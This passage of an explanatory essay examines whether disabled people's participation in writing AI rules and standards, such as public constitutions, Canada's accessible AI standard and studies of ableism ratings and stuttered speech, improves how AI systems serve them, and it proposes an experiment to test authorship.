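The disability principle passed despite all this, probably because hardly anyone opposes being understanding toward disabled people, and supporting it didn't require voters to give anything up. One of the researchers' starting statements said that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities", but nothing similar appears in the final constitution. Voters had more reason to disagree with that statement, since prioritizing one group may mean putting others second.

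### Does the process make the rules legitimate?

Huang and colleagues argue that their process was fair because all participants were equally able to express views and vote. They draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that people may accept principles they disagree with if the process for choosing them gave nobody an arbitrary advantage.

Equal access to a website doesn't make everyone equally able to use it, though. The researchers rewrote badly phrased statements where they could, turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence, for example, and removed those they couldn't understand. If someone with aphasia had written "Words gone, pictures pick", a moderator would have had to guess what it meant or delete it. The process for writing the rules could fail the same people the model fails.

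The researchers also removed proposals they couldn't carry out through a constitution, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events. That was sensible for training a model. But if a man who stammers had asked for the program to wait longer before it stops listening, they would probably have removed his proposal for the same reason, even though it is the change he needs most.

Huang and colleagues also treat the low level of conflict as a good sign for legitimacy. They measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, so 0 means everyone voted the same way and 1 means an even split. The median was 0.25, which is the score a statement would get if 80% agreed, 5% disagreed and 15% passed.

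This is evidence that Americans with some knowledge of AI can agree on many general rules, and a developer who ignored those rules would find it harder to claim public support. But people can agree that an AI should be helpful and still disagree about how it should handle a strangely worded request. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest showing participants examples of model behavior, as OpenAI later did. Neither study reports asking participants whether they accepted the finished rules. Their answers would be more direct evidence of legitimacy.

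A developer also doesn't need consensus for every change. Requiring broad agreement makes sense for a rule that affects everyone, such as whether a model may write tailored political messages. But if one woman wants to choose between two readings of her own messages, nobody else has to see those readings. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several sets of defaults for people with different values, and it could offer the same choice to people who communicate differently. A survey would then only need to show that some people want an option, not that most do.

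## Does it help when the people a system fails write the requirements?

A developer who wants to know what people with aphasia need from a photo assistant can ask them directly, instead of hoping that a few turn up in a sample of 1,000. Disability activists have long demanded more than being asked. Their slogan "nothing about us without us" means that disabled people should take part in every decision about them. UPIAS made a similar argument as early as 1975, when it objected that experts had drawn up an income plan for disabled people. The UN disability convention requires governments to closely consult disabled people and actively involve them, through the organizations that represent them.

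### Consulting, co-designing and deciding

People can take part in a decision to very different degrees. Suppose a company is choosing how long its dictation program should wait during a silence:

- In a consultation, it asks 20 people who stammer about a three-second limit and then decides by itself.
- In co-design, they work on the problem with the engineers, and may come up with a "finished" button that nobody at the company had considered.
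- With a vote, some of them sit on the committee that chooses.
- With a veto, the company can't release the change unless they agree.

People who hold two of twelve seats have little power if all they can do is vote. A veto would let them block bad changes, but they would still need other members' support to make good ones.

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programs, published a ladder of participation in 1969. She classed consultation as a form of tokenism because it doesn't assure people that anyone will act on what they say. OpenAI's 2025 survey was a consultation in this sense, although the company acted on some of the results.

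### Canada's standard

Canada has tried to put the principle into a technical standard, *CAN-ASC-6.2:2025 – Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Accessibility Standards Canada, 2025). Jutta Treviranus chaired the committee that developed it. Her research center, the Inclusive Design Research Centre, prepared the draft, according to the center's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems Standard*.

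The standard lists 17 committee members, from universities, companies, public bodies and groups such as the European Disability Forum. Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal agency, states that at least 30% of the experts on each of its committees are disabled, which would mean at least six people here. Its announcement, *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*, describes the committee as "primarily" people with disabilities and members of "equity-deserving groups", but neither document gives the number of disabled members separately. The agency pays disabled participants and provides accommodations. Its committees work by consensus, and this one formally approved the text, so the disabled members had more power than survey respondents do.

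Several of the requirements would apply to failures that ordinary tests and incident forms tend to miss:

| Requirement | A case it could help with |
|---|---|
| Report performance separately for disabled people | Dictation software with a good average score that fails people who stammer |
| Keep a public registry of harms and barriers, including those from low-impact decisions | The wrong photo album |
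| Take account of small harms that build up | An insulin pump that interrupts its user 286 times in a month |
| Offer an equally full and timely alternative to an AI decision | A voice check that rejects a customer whose voice has changed |
| Pay disabled people to test a system before use | A job-seeking chatbot for neurodivergent people |
| Set limits on unacceptable risk together with national disability organizations | A self-driving car that doesn't recognize an unusual wheelchair user |

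General AI rules leave more of this to companies. The committee wanted its standard to align with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that requires organizations to assess how their AI affects people but largely lets them choose which groups to examine and what to publish. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only serious incidents.

The Canadian standard also addresses a problem that better data won't solve, "statistical discrimination", which it defines as harm to people who are far from the average in the data. It notes that representing a group in proportion to its numbers doesn't prevent this harm. Treviranus's simulated cars, for example, chose the wrong answer with higher confidence after training on more examples of wheelchair users. The committee's remedy is to bar organizations from subjecting disabled people to AI-assisted decisions without their informed consent and an equivalent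 alternative.

The standard has two large weaknesses. It is voluntary, and the agency has no power to enforce it. It also sets few numerical thresholds. AI systems must perform "comparably" for disabled people, but a company could argue that a 10% error rate is comparable to 5%. The committee chose this approach because disabled people's needs vary so much and the technology keeps changing, and it expects more precise guidance to follow. Most of the duties to involve disabled people require only consultation, so a company that asks for their input and ignores it could claim to have complied with many of these clauses. The rule on risk limits is stronger, because the company has to set the limits with disability organizations.

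The standard shows that a committee with disabled members can produce unusually relevant requirements. But it came out in December 2025, and people seem to have published only announcements and commentary about it so far, so we don't know whether the requirements have improved any AI system. It is also unclear which clauses the disabled members contributed, since nobody wrote a version without their input for comparison.

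### What disabled people notice

Researchers have often studied disabled people without asking for their views. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) found that 90% of research on human-robot interaction excluded the perspectives of autistic people.

An early study of language models, *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), took the opposite approach, holding 19 online focus groups with 56 disabled people. Participants gave a chatbot prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job", discussed its answers and steered the conversation from there. They rarely called the answers blatantly offensive, but they were bothered by subtler problems, such as stories in which a disabled person exists to inspire others or waits for a non-disabled person to rescue them. A filter for insults would have missed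 most of this. The participants wanted developers to train the model on a wider range of disabled people's lives, using sources that present disability positively. *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports a similar problem with image generators, which gave 25 disabled participants the same few stock images of each disability.

These studies had no non-disabled participants, so they couldn't show whether other people would have noticed the same things. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, made that comparison. They collected 175 comments that were ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people, and 25 that were not. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several AI models to rate them for ableism on a ten-point scale:

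| Rater | Ableist comments | Other comments |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 8.23 | 3.62 |

The two groups of people gave the harmless comments almost the same score but differed by about a point on the ableist ones, so the disabled raters were not just harsher in general. Part of that gap may come from how the researchers chose the comments. They searched for posts in which disabled people had called something offensive, so other disabled people were likely to agree.

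The models, which date from 2024, rated some comments too low and others too high. Disabled people gave "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" an average toxicity rating of 8.40, while Gemini gave it 2.60. But Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. If a developer fixed the low ratings by making a filter more sensitive, the filter could delete disabled people's own objections to slurs.

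### Requests that change the goal

Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cripping AI* that the people a system fails often disagree with developers about what success is. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled people have reclaimed, and "cripping" a technology means exposing its assumptions about normal bodies and minds and rebuilding it around disabled people's experience. The paper sets out a framework and applies it to three cases from the researchers' earlier work, but it reports no new study of participants.

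One of these cases is stuttered speech. People who stutter reviewed a widely used set of recordings and disagreed with the existing labels on more than a quarter of the clips. They listened for things like breathing, tone and speed, whereas the original labelers had mostly followed fixed rules or obvious sounds. Some of this gap would probably appear between any two groups of labelers, since specialists also disagree about where a stutter begins and ends. But the difference matters in practice because developers often cut silences out of recordings before training, including the silences that are part of a person's speech when they block on a word.

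Many people who stutter also want the option of captions that keep their repetitions, because they see stuttering as a normal way to speak. For a speaker who chooses this, changing "see you on Th-Th-Thursday" to "see you on Thursday" is a transcription error. Testers can't calculate a meaningful word error rate until they know which version the speaker wants.

Tang and colleagues describe similar disagreements in their other two cases, and Gadiraju's focus groups add one more:

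| Group | What developers tend to assume | What disabled people reported or wanted |
|---|---|---|
| People who stutter | A good transcript leaves out repetitions | A choice between clean and verbatim captions |
| Blind pedestrians | The best route is the widest open space | Objects along the way, which help them work out where they are |
| Blind shoppers | A sighted person knows what to describe | Details such as nutrition labels |
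| Deaf signers | Interpreters' signing is a good benchmark | Systems based on how deaf people sign to each other |
| Chatbot users | A harmful answer is toxic or insulting | Checks for stereotypes such as the grateful person in need of rescue |

The point about interpreters comes partly from a survey of over 10,000 deaf signers in China, which found that fewer than 10% could fully understand the sign language interpretation on television. A system that copied those interpreters perfectly could score 100% even if most of its users couldn't fully understand it.

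The people in Anthropic's representative sample asked for an AI that is accessible and flexible toward disabled people. The requests in the table are much more specific, and an engineer could start work on most of them right away. This specificity is the best evidence for targeted participation. There is less evidence that acting on such requests improves a system, but Lea and colleagues removed most of the cut-offs that people who stutter had complained about.

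### Disabled readers who preferred the AI's version

Noticing a problem and writing a good rule about it are different skills. In the first half of a two-part study, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested better wording. The researchers merged these comments into one set of notes for each story, with some help from GPT-4o. They also had GPT-4o write its own notes.

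Just over 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets, believing that an AI had written both. They agreed with each set about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall, 23.4% preferred the human ones, and the rest had no preference. Participants liked the AI's consistency and accessible style but also valued the emotional depth of the human notes.

This result counts against the idea that disabled people will always prefer requirements that other disabled people wrote. But the human notes combined many people's comments, and the researchers had settled disagreements by including everything, whereas GPT-4o's notes had a single author. Readers may have been reacting to the editing. The human notes were slightly better at identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven stories, while the AI notes were better at correcting them in six of the seven. It might therefore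 make sense for disabled people to identify the problems and check the final text, and for a professional writer or a model to do the drafting.

### Criticisms of participation

One criticism is that participation gives disabled people more work. Smith and colleagues think it is unfair to expect disabled people to keep correcting other people's language, even for pay. Tang and colleagues point out that labeling recordings of one's own stutter can be upsetting, and that crowdwork sites often set time limits that exclude some disabled workers.

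Paying people properly answers part of this. Gadiraju and colleagues paid $450 for about three hours, or about $150 an hour. Smith's first group received $4.50 for a survey that averaged 18 minutes, or $15 an hour, though some who took longer got a bonus. Good organization helps too. Tang and colleagues found that when people who stutter interviewed each other for a speech dataset, the work became a rewarding community activity.

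A company can pay participants and still use them for publicity, which critics call "participation-washing". For example, it might invite a panel of disabled people to comment a week before a launch, photograph them and change nothing. Outsiders could detect this if the company published every request it received, along with its decision and the reason. OpenAI partly did so when it reported which of the public's proposals it had adopted, deferred or rejected.

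Another objection is that a few articulate people speak for a varied group. All of Smith's participants had a university degree and some training or coursework in diversity or disability. Only one of Gadiraju's 56 participants was non-verbal. All of Phutane's participants lived in the United States, although *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) has since collected ratings from disabled people in India as well. Even Smith's fairly similar participants often disagreed. Their agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.40 depending on the story, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

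This is a serious objection if the developer wants to know what most people with aphasia think. It is weaker if the developer wants to find faults, because one person can reveal a fault that affects many. Suppose a fault affects 30% of people with aphasia. The chance that at least one of ten testers runs into it is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.97

or 97%. With a fault that affects 5%, the chance falls to 40%. Ten people are therefore enough to find the common problems and will miss many rare ones. A panel of wheelchair users would probably not include anyone who moves backwards, so the developer still needs a good way to receive complaints.

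Disabled people's needs can also conflict, as those of blind and deaf colleagues can in a meeting. Giving each user separate settings resolves some of these conflicts, but some rules have to be the same for everyone, such as when a chatbot should treat an odd message as a sign of suicide risk. A committee that decides by consensus may struggle to agree on such a rule. It may settle on wording vague enough for every member to accept, which leaves the hard choice to the developer.

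The last criticism is that developers keep the final say whatever participants recommend. Companies have some good reasons for this. They are legally responsible for the product, and they may know about security risks that a panel doesn't. It would also be hard to justify letting 20 people who stammer veto a silence limit that affects millions of fluent speakers, though they would have a much stronger claim to veto a setting that only people who stammer will use.

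Each user can also hold a veto, instead of a panel. Under the Canadian standard, a deaf person should be able to refuse AI sign language interpretation and get a human interpreter without penalty. This right to refuse protects people who disagree with their representatives. Hiring disabled engineers would put more disabled people where companies make these decisions, but *From Awareness to Action* (2026) notes that little is known about how disabled developers influence accessibility work in their teams.

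### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares specifications written with and without the help of atypical users. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It had 22 mental health and legal professionals write rules for AI models in eight small groups. Each group worked once with a simple editor and once with a more elaborate one, in which members could test the rules together on sample conversations. The researchers found that 51.9% of the rules written with the elaborate editor were new compared with documents such as the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, versus 18.2% of those written with the simple one. One group wanted the model to warn users early on that the conversation isn't confidential.

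This controlled study compared editing tools and didn't test whether it matters who writes the rules. Feng and colleagues chose participants for their professional experience and advanced degrees, so therapists wrote the rules for users in distress, much as experts had written the income plan that UPIAS objected to. New rules also aren't necessarily better. Professionals who rated the rules of another group in their field gave similar scores whichever tool that group had used.

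Researchers could adapt the method to test authorship. Groups of four would write rules for how a photo assistant should handle unclear requests, with the same starting text, the same editor and plenty of time. There would be three kinds of group:

| Group | Members | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Four product staff | The starting text |
| Staff with interviews | Four product staff | The starting text and interviews with people who have aphasia |
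| Mixed | Two product staff and two people with aphasia | The starting text |

The middle row matters because taking part might help only by giving the staff information, which they could also get by reading. Each mixed group should include two people with aphasia because Feng and colleagues noticed that group members rarely challenged each other, and someone who was the only person with aphasia might find it especially hard to object.

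The researchers would then train the same model separately on each set of rules, keeping everything else the same, as Huang and colleagues did with their two constitutions. Other people with aphasia would try tasks such as collecting a sister's joke pictures, without knowing which version they had. The researchers would record whether they succeeded, how many attempts they needed and whether they noticed the model's mistakes. Typical users would do the same tasks, to show whether the new rules made the model less useful to them.

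Suppose 60% of testers with aphasia succeed with the staff-only rules and 75% with the mixed groups' rules. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² = 149

testers for each kind of group. They would need somewhat more in practice, because people who test the same set of rules will run into the same faults. They would also need many sets of rules of each kind, perhaps 20, since with only one of each a single talented writer could decide the result. If each tester tried a version from every kind of group in random order, the study would need far fewer people.

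If the mixed groups' rules work best, developers have a practical reason to write the rules with users. If the interviews help just as much, developers could get the same improvement by listening carefully to users, and the case for including users in the writing would rest on fairness. If the rules differ but the models behave alike, developers should fix the training before changing who writes the rules.
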